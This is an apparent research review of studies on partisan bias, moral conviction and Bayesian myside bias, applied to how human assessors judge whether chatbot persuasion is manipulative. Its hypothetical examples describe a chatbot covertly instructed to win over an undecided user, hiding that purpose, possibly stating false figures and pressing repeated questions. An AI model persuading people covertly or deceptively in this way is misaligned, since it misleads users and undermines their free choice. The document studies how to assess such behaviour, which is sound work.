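The word "manipulative" is open to interpretation, but *They Saw a Protest* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2012) found that people also disagree about more concrete questions, such as whether somebody stood in a doorway.

Participants acted as jurors in a case brought by demonstrators against the police, who had broken up their protest. The police said the demonstrators had threatened people and blocked their way into a building, and the demonstrators said they had only argued passionately. Everyone watched the same video, but half believed it showed a protest against abortion outside a clinic, and the other half believed it showed a protest outside a military recruitment centre against "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that excluded openly gay people from the armed forces. They then had to apply a law that, as the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy summarises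 it, forbids intentionally obstructing, intimidating or threatening people who want to enter or leave.

The researchers could not find stock footage that would pass for both kinds of protest, because real ones attract visibly different crowds. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see "They Saw a Protest"*, they instead used footage of members of the Westboro Church, who preach hatred of gay people, facing a large crowd of counter-demonstrators in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They cut usable scenes from 90 minutes of footage and checked that viewers would believe it showed either kind of protest.

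They sorted participants by outlook rather than party. One scale ran from hierarchical to egalitarian. The other ran from individualist to communitarian, based on whether people thought individuals or the community should be responsible for a person's welfare. Abortion tends to divide hierarchical communitarians, who more often oppose it, from egalitarian individualists. The percentages below show how many participants in each group saw the demonstrators blocking pedestrians.

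| Outlook | Told it was an abortion clinic | Told it was a recruitment centre | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarian | 39% | 74% | 35 points |
| Egalitarian individualist | 76% | 45% | 31 points |
| Hierarchical individualist | 62% | 83% | 21 points |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 56% | 35% | 21 points |

Hierarchical individualists reported blocking more often than egalitarian communitarians in both versions. They may have been stricter, or the two groups may count different things as blocking. Neither possibility explains why each group's judgments changed with the demonstrators' cause. The law doesn't explain it either, because American courts allow the police to stop threats and obstruction whatever the message, so the cause should have made no difference.

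"Blocking" is still slightly vague, so two people can agree on where a demonstrator stood and disagree about whether he blocked a pedestrian who had to walk around him. However, participants' answers showed a similar pattern when the question was whether demonstrators had screamed in pedestrians' faces, which leaves less room for interpretation. Some participants may also have noticed the blocking, thought it justified and denied it. A researcher who collects verdicts on transcripts would have the same problem in either case, because she sees only the verdict.

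The experiment raises a difficulty for the checklists that researchers use to make verdicts on persuasion more objective. It seems that assessors can tell whether a persuader nagged or threatened the target without taking a side in the dispute, but the same seems true of whether a demonstrator got in someone's way. I expect the effect to be smaller for transcripts, which are easier to check than a crowded video because the assessor can reread them and quote the offending line. But the assessor still has to judge how forceful a sentence is before calling it pressure.

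There appears to be no direct replication. The closest is an experiment by Hennessey, Feinberg and Wilson (2021), in *How political partisanship can shape memories and perceptions of identical protest events*. They showed participants 87 seconds of footage from the 2017 Women's March, a peaceful protest prompted largely by Donald Trump's inauguration, and analysed the answers of 351 Americans. Participants said how often they had seen various things, including nine that would reflect badly on the marchers and were not in the footage.

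Trump supporters reported an average of 1.6 of these nine things, and other participants reported 0.9. For example, 13.8% of Trump supporters said they had seen marchers breaking windows, compared with 5.4% of the others. The two groups were equally likely to imagine harmless things, such as pets, and did not differ significantly in recognising what was really there, so careless watching by Trump supporters does not explain the difference.

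Only a minority of Trump supporters falsely remembered seeing broken windows. Hennessey and colleagues also told all participants the protest's real cause, so they could not test whether Trump supporters would have imagined as much at a march for Trump. People who expect trouble at any demonstration might make the same mistakes whatever the cause. The original experiment avoids this problem by varying the cause, but Hennessey and colleagues could compare the answers with what the footage showed. Together, the two studies make it likely that political sympathy can affect even reports of plain facts.

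### Judges, lawyers and the kind of training that helps

The senior officials and mayors judged automatic enrolment by its goal despite having plenty of experience. Judges do better on legal questions. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) gave two legal problems to 253 state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public, and varied a politically charged but legally irrelevant detail.

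In the first problem, a law forbade people to leave "junk" or "other debris" in a wildlife preserve. The defendants had left 400 large, refillable water containers in the desert on the Mexican border. In one version they were aid workers who wanted migrants to find the water, and in the other they were building a border fence and meant to drink it themselves. A judge could reasonably decide either way whether a refillable container counts as debris, but the decision shouldn't depend on whom the water was for.

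In the second problem, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family-planning centre, warning it that a job applicant was on the opposing side of the abortion debate. The centre either provided information on abortion services or counselled women on alternatives. Participants had to decide whether the officer could be convicted despite not knowing that the law prohibited the leak.

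Public respondents' answers followed their cultural values, and law students' answers did so only modestly less. The judges' and lawyers' answers did not vary with their values, and both groups largely agreed among themselves.

The judges' views on the risks of climate change, legal marijuana and other contested matters split along cultural lines, just as the public's did. Whatever protected them from bias on the legal problems did not work outside the law. This counts against one explanation that Kahan and colleagues considered, that legal training makes people less biased in general. They also considered whether the protection comes from the habit of neutrality that judges acquire on the bench, but the lawyers, who have no such habit, were protected as well.

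Their preferred explanation is what the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense". Through training and practice, lawyers learn to recognise types of case and notice the features that matter for deciding them. An experienced lawyer who reads about the water containers thinks about the meaning of "debris" and pays little attention to the migrants. The law students in the experiment, who came from Harvard, Yale and two other law schools, had already learned a good deal of critical reasoning but had less practice than experienced lawyers.

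This explanation fits the finding that more intelligent people show as much myside bias as others. It is not proven, because Kahan and colleagues compared people at different career stages and did not follow anyone through training. Students and judges also differ in age and many other ways.

An earlier experiment by Redding and Reppucci, which Kahan and colleagues describe, hints at the limits of the protection. Judges and law students considered research on whether the death penalty deters crime. In both groups, existing opinions were related to whether participants would treat the research as decisive for the constitutionality of the penalty. Among the students but not the judges, opinions were also related to whether they thought a court should admit the research as evidence. Admissibility is a narrower question with rules that judges apply routinely, while constitutionality leaves more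 room for a judge's values, some of which are a proper part of the legal decision. Kahan and colleagues warn that the design makes these results hard to interpret, since unbiased people with different background knowledge might also have weighed the research differently.

Professionals may therefore resist bias when they have a shared rule about which features count and long practice applying it to similar cases. The officials who judged automatic enrolment knew a lot about policy but had neither. Their work had not taught them a test for whether a default is manipulative, and the question invited them to consult their feelings. This comparison is indirect because the two research teams used different tasks and different kinds of political cue, and neither asked judges to rate nudges.

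If the comparison holds, hiring lawyers to assess chatbot transcripts would not be enough. A lawyer who reads the exchange between Dana and the chatbot has no statute to interpret, no agreed definition of manipulation and no precedents on when mentioning a daughter becomes a guilt trip. A research group could try to develop something like situation sense in its assessors by writing a narrow rule and having them practise on many worked examples with the causes mixed. It is an open question whether a few days of this training could do what years of legal practice seem to do.

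### When the method changes but the side does not

Some research on political communication compares different methods used by the same side. In June 2020, during the protests after George Floyd's murder, political scientists surveyed 1,019 American adults about photographs that Donald Trump's administration had posted on social media. One showed Trump marching in front of the White House with senior officials, including the country's top general. Another showed him addressing security forces. The researchers classed both as "hard propaganda", meaning heavy-handed displays of power more typical of authoritarian governments. They used a third photograph, of Trump at his desk in the Oval Office, as the baseline.

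Each participant saw two of the three photographs and chose the more appropriate one for a press release. Trump's opponents were about 15 percentage points less likely to choose the march than the Oval Office, and about 8 points less likely to choose the security forces, although the 8-point difference was not quite statistically significant. The researchers had expected his supporters to find the displays of power more appropriate than the ordinary photograph. Supporters saw the displays as stronger but showed no clear preference when choosing the more appropriate photograph.

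This could be partisan bias, since supporters may have excused in their own president what they would have condemned in another. But every photograph showed Trump, and people who dislike displays of force may have been more likely to oppose him already. In that case, his opponents would also have objected to a Democratic president who marched out with a general. Participants also only compared the photographs with each other, so a supporter who found all three appropriate and an opponent who found all three appalling would both have had to pick one.

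The experiment in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* has the same gap, although it compares methods more systematically. In early 2026, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch recruited 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them and imagined that a campaign had contacted them about it through either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. The campaigner or chatbot either gave information and left them to decide what to do with it, or tried to change their mind with "persuasion techniques" and arguments adapted to what they said.

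Participants rated how acceptable the approach was on three seven-point questions, including whether it felt manipulative. Persuasion lowered acceptability by 0.50 points in the United States and 0.57 in the United Kingdom, compared with giving information. Using a chatbot instead of a human lowered it by 0.58 and 0.55 points. Each of these effects is between a third and two fifths of a standard deviation. The researchers had predicted that persuasion by a chatbot would be especially unpopular, but using a chatbot lowered acceptability no more when it tried to persuade than when it only informed.

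People apparently resented persuasion as pressure on themselves, and saw the chatbot more as a breach of the rules for campaigning. Persuasion increased their sense that the campaign threatened their freedom to choose by 0.87 points in the United States and 0.79 in the United Kingdom, while the chatbot increased it by only 0.19 and 0.27. But the chatbot increased agreement that this "is not how campaigns should operate" more than persuasion did.

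So people's verdicts on persuasion depend on the method as well as on whether they agree with the cause. In the first of those studies, agreeing with the goal improved strong partisans' ratings of nudges by 0.44 standard deviations, and the effects of method here are only a little smaller. The comparison is rough because the descriptions of persuasion used words that already sound suspicious, and because participants imagined being the target rather than assessing an exchange between others.

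All four descriptions also stated that the campaign held a position different from the participant's own. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge this as a limitation and suggest the penalties may be strongest when outreach comes from an opposing side. Average acceptability was below the midpoint of the scale in both countries, and some of that disapproval may have been of the cause. In the United States, people with warmer feelings towards their opponents penalised the chatbot less, which would make sense if hostility to the other side adds to the objection. The British results showed no such pattern. The experiment can't show whether someone who resents a chatbot that argues for more immigration would object as much to one that argues for less.

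## Moral conviction and the acceptance of unfair means

Some people see immigration as a policy question and could lose a vote on it without much bitterness, while others see it as a question of right and wrong. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, argues that people who see an issue in moral terms judge a procedure largely by whether it produces the outcome they think is right. If so, the assessors who care most about a cause may be the worst placed to judge whether someone promoted it fairly.

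### Measuring moral conviction

Moral conviction is the sense that one's stance is a matter of right and wrong rather than preference. Researchers measure it by asking people about their own views. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) lists questions such as how much a person's feelings about an issue are connected to their "core moral beliefs or convictions", with five possible answers from "not at all" to "very much". Researchers do not decide in advance which issues are moral, because people can hold the same position for different reasons. One supporter of legal abortion may see a basic right at stake, while another may want a safeguard against an unwanted pregnancy.

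Researchers measure the strength of an attitude, meaning how extreme, important and certain it is, with separate questions from those on moral conviction. A man can be certain that his town needs a bypass, and care about it a great deal, while thinking of it purely as a traffic problem. Researchers put both sets of answers into one statistical model to test whether moral conviction predicts anything beyond what attitude strength does. Across 21 issues, people with more moral conviction were more likely to regard their stance as objectively true (r = 0.50) and as valid in every time and culture (r = 0.44), and these links remained after accounting for strength. Asking assessors only how strongly they support a policy would therefore miss their moral conviction.

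Skitka's explanation, the value protection model, is based on identity. People hold broad values, such as equality or the sanctity of life, but express each through a few chosen stances, which she calls moral mandates. Someone might express a belief in the sanctity of life by opposing abortion, without giving much thought to the death penalty. People protect their mandates because abandoning one would feel like becoming a worse person.

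According to the model, people without a mandate have no clear idea of the right outcome, and use the fairness of the procedure to judge whether the result was fair. People with a mandate check the result against that mandate. If the result conflicts with it, they search for flaws that would explain how the procedure failed, and think less of the procedure. If the result matches it, they have little reason to think about the procedure, so a match should raise their opinion of the procedure less than a conflict would lower it.

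People with moral mandates do not seem to distrust institutions from the start. Skitka (2002) found that having a mandate on abortion, civil rights or immigration was unrelated to how fair people thought political institutions were, as long as those institutions did not threaten the mandate. The link between moral conviction and personal identity is less settled. *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* (2025) treats it as a hypothesis, alongside the rival possibility that moral convictions mainly express group membership. If they do, the effect of a mandate will be hard to distinguish from partisan bias.

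### A trial and a shooting

*When Due Process Is of No Consequence* (Skitka and Houston, 2001) tested the model with a murder case. In the study, 136 students read a newspaper report about a former burglar on trial for killing a young couple, and judged the case as outside observers. Some students learned that the defendant had bragged to friends about the murders, some that a friend of his had bragged about committing them, and some only that people who knew the case disagreed about his guilt. The police didn't know about the bragging. The detective either admitted to a magistrate that he could not vouch for his informant, or lied to get a search warrant. The jury then either convicted or acquitted the defendant.

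Whether the verdict matched the defendant's guilt explained 41% of the variation in students' ratings of the outcome's fairness, while the detective's conduct explained 3%. The detective's conduct made a difference only when guilt was unclear. In those cases, the average rating on a scale from −4 to 4 was 1.04 after an honest investigation and −0.41 after a dishonest one, but even that difference just missed statistical significance.

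The students had noticed the lie, though. It explained 32% of the variation in their ratings of whether the detective cared about the defendant's legal rights, and 17% in their ratings of the fairness of the investigation and trial as a whole. The lie had a larger effect when the question was more directly about the means.

Students' ratings of the process also depended on the result. When the defendant was guilty, they rated the process at 1.06 if the jury convicted him and −0.09 if it acquitted him. The averages for the innocent defendant suggest a far larger gap (1.66 for acquittal and −2.21 for conviction). But the paper's significance tests are weaker for the innocent defendant than for the guilty one, which is hard to reconcile with those averages, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

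Perhaps a lie about an informant is a smaller wrong than convicting an innocent man. In a second experiment, with 123 students, Skitka and Houston used a more serious wrong than a lie. The defendant died in every version, either executed after a proper trial or shot on his way into court by a victim's father.

Students who believed they knew whether the defendant was guilty rated his death about as fair after the shooting as after the trial. With only some 20 students for each version, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The trial scored three points higher than the shooting on questions about whether the defendant had been able to present his case, but only half a point higher on the overall fairness of the procedures (0.30 against −0.23). Changing the defendant from innocent to guilty raised the overall rating by two points (from −0.59 to 1.44). His guilt was not evidence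 about the procedure in the shooting, because nothing in the story suggested that the father knew more in one version than in another. It could be evidence about the trial, since one could argue that a trial which convicts an innocent man must have gone wrong somewhere.

### Whether procedures still matter

Almost everyone agrees that murderers should be punished, so these experiments provide little evidence about disputed causes. In 2000, Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen studied a real dispute, over the custody of five-year-old Elián González. He had survived the sinking of a boat from Cuba in which his mother drowned, and both his father in Cuba and his relatives in Miami wanted custody. They surveyed a random national sample of Americans several weeks before federal agents seized the boy in a dawn raid, again just after the raid, and again on the day he returned to Cuba.

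According to Skitka and Houston, the strength of people's moral mandate about the case best predicted how fair they later found both the procedure and the outcome. Their views of the authorities' fairness before the raid did not significantly improve the prediction. Skitka and colleagues describe a similar result for the Supreme Court's 2006 decision on physician-assisted suicide in Oregon. Opponents with strong moral convictions thought the decision unfair regardless of how legitimate they had considered the Court beforehand. A later study of the Court's ruling on same-sex marriage replicated the finding.

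Newspaper editorials about Rodney King, whom Los Angeles police officers beat in 1991, may show writers searching for flaws in a procedure. *When Outcomes Prompt Criticism of Procedures* (Mullen and Skitka, 2006) reports that editorials discussed the trial's procedures only after the jury had acquitted the officers, although there had been reasons for concern earlier. But an unexpected verdict is news, and editorial writers would have had to explain it whatever their convictions.

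Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler objected in 2008 that procedures still matter to people with moral convictions. Tyler is a leading proponent of procedural justice theory, which holds that people accept authorities mainly because those authorities act fairly. Skitka and Mullen replied that year with *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness*, in which "often" is a weaker claim than "of no consequence".

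Surveys have trouble showing whether people reject a decision because they think the procedure was unfair, since people who dislike a decision may rate the procedure lower afterwards. Experiments avoid this problem by varying the procedure. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (Alam and Rai, 2025) reports three such experiments. Participants read that local police had punished a man named John for protesting in a park, either against government corruption or against laws that ban cruelty to animals. The police had a reputation either for fairness or for corruption and bias. Participants then rated how legitimate, trustworthy and fair the police were.

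The table shows roughly how much of the variation in ratings of the procedure or the police each factor explained. The two research teams calculated this with slightly different formulas.

| Experiment | Fair or unfair means | Right or wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Honest or lying detective, 136 students | 17% | 14% |
| Trial or shooting, 123 students | 9% | 23% |
| John's protest, 608 adults | 4% | 12% |
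| John's protest, 272 people with criminal records | 7% | 13% |
| John's fliers about litter, 517 adults | 5% | 11% |

The means had an effect in all five experiments, which gives Napier and Tyler some support, but the result usually had a larger effect. In Alam and Rai's experiments, a reputation for fairness improved ratings of the police by about the same amount whether or not participants agreed with John. Participants added the two considerations together rather than ignoring one because of the other.

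The last experiment complicates Skitka's account. Alam and Rai replaced the protest with fliers that either discouraged litter or defended people's freedom to drop it, because few people have deep moral convictions about litter. They thought the reputation of the police might matter more in such a case, but agreement with John mattered almost as much as before. This suggests that ordinary moral agreement is enough to influence judgments of legitimacy. Their comparison between means and ends is still rough because, as they acknowledge, the differences between John's causes were starker than those between the police departments, and a department's reputation is a weaker cue than watching an officer break the rules.

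### Lying for a shared cause

Mueller and Skitka (2017), in *Liars, Damned Liars, and Zealots*, come closest to the problem of judging persuasion. Participants in a 2014 survey read a political monologue that they believed had aired on public radio. It was about federal funding for Planned Parenthood, which provides contraception, abortions and other reproductive health care. According to UIC's *Study examines tolerance of political lies for shared views*, the researchers then told a random subset of participants that the monologue was true and the rest that it was false. Participants said how justified the speaker had been in delivering it, then reported their own stance and how far it was a moral conviction.

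All participants valued honesty, but they were more accepting of the speaker if the monologue served a cause they held strong moral convictions about, and more critical if it served the opposing cause. Both effects appeared whether the monologue was true or false.

Moral conviction also raised participants' opinion of honest advocacy for their side and lowered their opinion of honest advocacy against it, so the common summary that people excuse lies told for their own side is slightly misleading. An assessor with strong convictions might still prefer an honest ally to a lying one, and so correctly rank two transcripts that argue for the same side. The assessor is more likely to go wrong when comparing a dishonest ally with an honest opponent. Belief seems to affect ratings of argument quality similarly.

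The wording of the question also matters, because someone can believe that a lie was unfair to the listeners but justified by what was at stake. Mueller suggests that supporters saw the lies as an "acceptable and perhaps necessary means to achieve a higher moral end", and they may still have recognised that the means were unfair. A researcher who asks such people whether a chatbot's behaviour was "justified" or "acceptable" could easily mistake a yes for a judgment that the behaviour was legitimate.

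Mueller and Skitka told participants that the monologue was false, whereas an assessor usually has to notice a falsehood without being told. Priya never questioned the chatbot's figure of forty arrests, because it was about what she expected. With real transcripts, moral conviction could therefore make a lie both harder to notice and easier to forgive. The experiment is weaker evidence about what moral conviction causes, because the researchers could not assign convictions at random. They also measured convictions after participants had judged the speaker, so some people may have reported a stronger conviction to fit the judgment they had just made.

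It is uncertain how far this tolerance extends. Skitka told UIC that people are uncomfortable excusing "heinous crimes" for a moral end but comparatively tolerant of lying. In their 2021 review, Skitka and colleagues say that people tolerate "nearly any means, including lying and violence", if it achieves a morally preferred end. The difference hardly matters for persuasion, since even the more cautious claim covers the methods a chatbot is likely to use.

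### When one-sidedness looks like good thinking

Most people agree that lying is wrong, but fewer object to leaving out the other side's case. In *Myside Bias in Thinking about Abortion* (1995), Jonathan Baron asked college students to make notes on the morality of early abortion, as if for a class discussion, and then to grade notes by hypothetical students. Most gave higher grades to notes that argued only one side than to notes that covered both, even when that side was not their own.

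Students who preferred one-sided notes also tended to write them. Baron concluded that myside bias comes partly from people's beliefs about what good thinking is. On this view, someone who ignores the opposing case may be trying to meet their own standard of good thinking rather than protect a stance.

The students in Baron's study were lenient towards both sides, which complicates the picture of assessors who favour their own. Suppose Priya and Martin are lenient in the same way. Both might approve of a chatbot that gave Dana only the case for the cameras, and also of one that gave her only the case against. Neither would show myside bias, but their agreement would show only that they had the same standard, which might be a poor one, even though it would look like good evidence that the persuasion was fair. An assessor who condemned every one-sided message would be equally consistent, but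 would condemn most honest campaigners.

A student who prepares one-sided notes for a class discussion can expect classmates to supply the other side, much as a barrister relies on the opposing barrister. Dana, who was undecided, had nobody to do this. She asked what looked like a neutral source for help and did not know that it had instructions to win her support. The same selection of arguments could be unfair in that conversation even if it were fair in a leaflet with a campaign's name on it.

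Assessors who are asked whether one-sided advocacy was "fair" must decide for themselves which of these situations the question is about. Researchers could instead ask whether the target knew the persuader was arguing for one side, whether the target could easily hear the other side, and what the persuader left out. The answers in the detective experiment give some reason to expect that assessors will pay more attention to the means if the questions are this narrow.

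Moral conviction will still affect how much an omission seems to matter. Researchers could ask assessors how strongly they hold their stance and how far they see it as a matter of right and wrong, and then at least check whether those with the most moral conviction disagree most.

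## When different prior beliefs justify different verdicts

Suppose Martin has read several reliable reports of police officers acting on a camera's match without checking it. When the chatbot tells Dana that an officer checks every match, he thinks the claim is probably false, so he trusts the chatbot less. This seems reasonable, because someone who has good reason to think a claim is false also has reason to distrust whoever makes it. Two assessors might therefore reach different verdicts on the same transcript without either being biased.

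### How far prior beliefs can divide two assessors

Imagine that there are two types of persuader. When a question has a yes-or-no answer, an honest persuader gives the right one 90% of the time, and a careless persuader gives it 50% of the time. An assessor reads a claim by a persuader who is equally likely to be of either type. If the assessor is 90% sure that the claim is true, the probability that an honest persuader would make it is

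0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The first product is for the case in which the claim is true and the honest persuader gets it right. The second is for the case in which it is false and the honest persuader gets it wrong. A careless persuader would make the claim with a probability of 0.5, whatever the truth. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that this persuader is honest:

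0.82 / (0.82 + 0.50) ≈ 62%

For an assessor who is only 10% sure of the claim, 0.82 becomes 0.18 and the answer falls to 26%.

| Prior belief in the claim | Belief that the persuader is honest | Belief in the claim after reading it | Belief that the persuader is honest after three such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 95% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| 10% | 26% | 21% | 4% |

Neither assessor wants the persuader to be honest or careless, and both would apply the same rule to a persuader on the other side. Yet after three claims, one assessor is fairly confident in the persuader and the other has almost no confidence left. The last column assumes that the three claims are unrelated. Claims about a single policy are usually related, so real assessors should diverge more slowly. But a chatbot can make dozens of claims in a conversation, so they could still end up far apart.

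The sceptical assessor's belief in the claim rises from 10% to 21%, while their trust in the persuader roughly halves. This fits Guess and Coppock's finding that people who think poorly of a study can still move towards its conclusion.

The assessors disagree about the persuader only while the truth of the claim is unsettled. If a fact-checker they both trust confirms the claim, both should think the persuader 64% likely to be honest (0.9 / 1.4). If the fact-checker refutes it, both should think 17% (0.1 / 0.6). Real partisans seem capable of something similar. *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) reports that people at first favoured information from their own side, but learned to trust credible sources from either party after receiving outside feedback.

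### Whether myside bias can be rational

In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993), Jonathan Koehler asked advanced science students, and researchers on both sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception, to judge research reports. They gave higher marks to reports that agreed with their existing beliefs. His Bayesian analysis suggested that this preference might be defensible, although he also gave reasons for scientists not to judge evidence that way.

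The effect was larger for overall judgments, such as the quality of the methods, than for specific ones, such as whether the researchers had randomised properly. A rational reader could show the same pattern. If a study contradicts something well established, the reader can suspect a flaw without knowing where it is, and rate the whole study lower. But that suspicion doesn't justify a lower rating for the randomisation if the report describes it fully and it looks sound.

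Baccini and Hartmann (2022), in *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation*, modeled the bias mathematically and then tried to justify it. They start from the bias itself and two findings about it: neutral people tend not to show it, and people with stronger beliefs show more of it. The first table's column on trust after one claim has the same pattern. The neutral assessor's trust stays at 50%, and the others' trust moves away from it. Neither finding by itself is therefore a sign of motivated reasoning.

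In the model, x is the probability of an argument's premise if the conclusion is false, divided by its probability if the conclusion is true. A value below 1 means that the argument supports the conclusion. A reader whose prior belief in the conclusion is b uses a distorted value instead:

x′ = x × 2(1 − b)^γ / (b^γ + (1 − b)^γ)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly belief distorts the argument's weight. If γ = ½ and an argument's premise is twice as probable when the conclusion is true, a reader who is 90% sure of the conclusion treats the premise as four times as probable, and a reader who is 10% sure treats it as only 1.33 times as probable. For an equally strong argument against the conclusion, the first reader's x′ is exactly 1, so they give the argument no weight.

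Baccini and Hartmann justify this on the grounds that an argument prompts readers to check whether its conclusion fits their other beliefs. They treat a good fit as further evidence for the conclusion, which readers can properly add to the weight of the argument. This may count the fit twice, because it presumably helped to form the reader's prior belief. Baccini and Hartmann accept that it did, but say they are asking whether the conclusion fits in light of the new argument. In their equations, though, the extra evidence depends only on b and γ, so it adds the same amount for a believer whether the argument is strong or weak. That makes it look more like the prior belief counted again than a response to the argument.

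The order of arguments also matters in the model. Someone who starts undecided and hears two equally strong arguments, one on each side, becomes about 55% sure of the conclusion if the supporting argument comes first and 46% sure if it comes second (again with γ = ½). Under ordinary Bayesian updating, they would end at 50% either way. Baccini and Hartmann did not test the model on people, though they consider it specific enough to test. Until someone does, the model shows that a bias of this form can follow from certain assumptions, but not that those assumptions explain the bias of real assessors.

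### What else changes when researchers switch the result

The objection applies to the designs behind much of the evidence for partisan bias. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) criticise two of them in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. In outcome switching, researchers describe the same methods as producing either a result that fits participants' views or one that conflicts with them, as Lord and colleagues did with research on the death penalty. In party cue designs, researchers attribute the same information to one party or the other.

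Both designs assume that switching the result or the label affects participants' judgments only by changing whether they want to accept the material. Statisticians call this assumption excludability. Tappin and colleagues argue that the switch often violates it by changing other things that affect people's reasoning. A student who believes that the death penalty deters murder will find a study showing no deterrence both unwelcome and surprising, and the surprise alone could make the student suspect an error. Randomly deciding who reads which version does not help, because every student who gets the unwelcome result also gets the surprising one.

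Party labels can also carry information. If someone trusts the Obama administration's judgment, its support for a policy is evidence that the policy is sound. Participants in Tannenbaum and colleagues' comparison of Obama and Bush may have used the labels this way. This is especially plausible because the researchers excluded people who already knew about the pension law, who had the least need of the label.

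### The dispute over the 51 experiments

In *False Equivalence*, Baron and Jost made the same objection to Ditto and colleagues' pooled estimate of partisan bias, writing that it is "perfectly rational to evaluate new information on the basis of prior beliefs".

Ditto et al. replied that this confuses two steps. Bayes' theorem describes how to combine a prior belief with the strength of new evidence, but not how to judge that strength. There are independent standards for that, such as whether a study used a proper comparison group. People who judged evidence only by whether it agreed with their beliefs would reject good contrary evidence and could never correct a mistake. Ditto et al. had therefore left out experiments that measured only general attitudes after people read the evidence, and kept those in which people evaluated the evidence itself.

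The reply works better for some materials than for others. When readers can see everything relevant to the quality of an argument, their belief in its conclusion should make little difference. But readers of a persuasive message usually can't see how the persuader chose the facts or whether the persuader checked them, so they have to infer how reliable the persuader is. What they already know about the subject is legitimate evidence of that. Using this knowledge doesn't have to close their minds, since the sceptic in the first table moved towards the claim.

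Ditto et al. also asked 401 Americans about results like those in the experiments, and in each case more than 90% called them evidence of bias. This helps predict how the public would regard assessors who behaved this way, but it can't settle what rationality requires.

Ditto et al.'s best evidence comes from three experiments on how people judge conduct. In one, people judged the same ambiguous ballot mark to be a valid vote if it favoured their candidate and invalid if it favoured the opponent. In another, they thought the same dirty campaign trick was worse when the other party used it. The third is Kahan and colleagues' protest video experiment. A participant might reasonably believe that the other side plays more dirty tricks, but that doesn't make any particular trick worse when the other side plays it. Ditto et al. conclude that a vague belief in the superiority of one's own side cannot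 justify such specific judgments. They concede that relying on a trusted party's endorsement is a reasonable way to judge an unfamiliar policy.

The protest video is the least certain case of bias of the three. Viewers could not always see clearly what happened at the door, and someone with good evidence that one movement's protesters often block doorways might reasonably use it to judge the unclear moments. That would justify some difference between the groups, but hardly one of 35 points when everyone watched the same footage.

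### Experiments that separate motive from belief

To learn whether motives have their own effect, researchers need to vary the motive while keeping people's knowledge the same. *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* (Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski, 2026) did this in two experiments with a total of 1,411 American adults. According to the Association for Psychological Science, over 600 people took a personality test that supposedly placed them on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, but the researchers actually assigned them at random.

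Participants then judged whether statements were true, for example that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. The researchers measured how well participants distinguished true statements from false ones separately from how readily they accepted statements in general, because a count of errors would mix the two. Participants more readily accepted statements that flattered their own team than statements that flattered the other. Members of Team Spain had no more prior knowledge in Spain's favour than members of Team Greece, so different prior beliefs cannot explain the result.

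A motive can therefore produce bias without knowledge. It is less clear how much of ordinary partisan bias comes from motive. Most Americans presumably have to guess how many Nobel Prizes Spain and Greece have won, and guesses are easily swayed. On the other hand, few people can care as much about a team they joined ten minutes ago as about a party they have supported for decades. *Of preferences and priors*, which reports four studies of real partisans with 4,010 participants, suggests that what people want to be true and what they already believe independently bias their evaluations of politically relevant science.

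Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning*, varied the order of information instead. A rational person who learns the same facts in a different order should end up with the same belief. But if a party's endorsement makes people want to accept or reject a policy, it should affect how they read later arguments, but not those they have already read. The endorsement should then have a larger effect when it comes first.

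Their first experiment used real ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties, so they could truthfully tell some participants that two Democrats supported a measure and two Republicans opposed it, and tell others the reverse. One was a Colorado proposal for ranked-choice voting. The 1,500 participants, split about equally between the parties, also read a reason for or against each measure, either before or after the endorsements.

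The familiar signs of bias all appeared. Participants rated reasons that matched their initial view about 10 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale. They were also about 12 points more likely to say they would vote for a measure if their own party's politicians endorsed it than if the other party's did. The difference between giving them a reason for the measure and a reason against it was about 5 points. But the endorsement had no larger effect when it came first, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an increase of more than about one point. Participants' memory of the reasons showed no sign of motivated reasoning either.

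In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari removed the party labels and told another 1,500 people that they would have to write an argument for or against each measure. The researchers assigned the sides at random and offered a bonus for persuasive arguments. Some participants learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the measure, and others learned it afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people who argued for the measure ended up about 7 points more favourable to it than people who argued against it. Among those who learned it beforehand, the gap was nearly 12 points. Knowing which side they had to defend evidently affected how participants took in the information.

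Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may trigger motivated reasoning more than partisanship does. This is encouraging for studies of AI persuasion, because assessors usually evaluate an exchange without having to defend a side. A research group that wants assessors to debate a transcript would be wise to have them read and rate it first.

The null result in the first experiment has limits, though. The propositions had no strong partisan history, so the parties' endorsements may not have given participants much reason to care. Participants who reconsidered the arguments after learning which party supported the measure could also have been biased without showing an effect of order. And the design cannot detect motives that shaped people's beliefs before the experiment. Assessors of a transcript about abortion or immigration bring such beliefs to the task, and neither they nor the researcher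 may be able to tell how much those beliefs owe to wishful thinking.

### Which parts of a legitimacy verdict the objection covers

The objection is strongest for judgments about accuracy and deception. If Martin doubts that officers check every match, he has reason to think the chatbot said something false, and some reason to think it was careless or lying. The same goes for judgments about omission and appeals to emotion, as far as they depend on facts.

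The objection hardly applies to pressure. If a chatbot asks Dana the same question five times after she has declined to answer, the accuracy of the cameras doesn't affect how often the chatbot asked or whether it hid its purpose from her.

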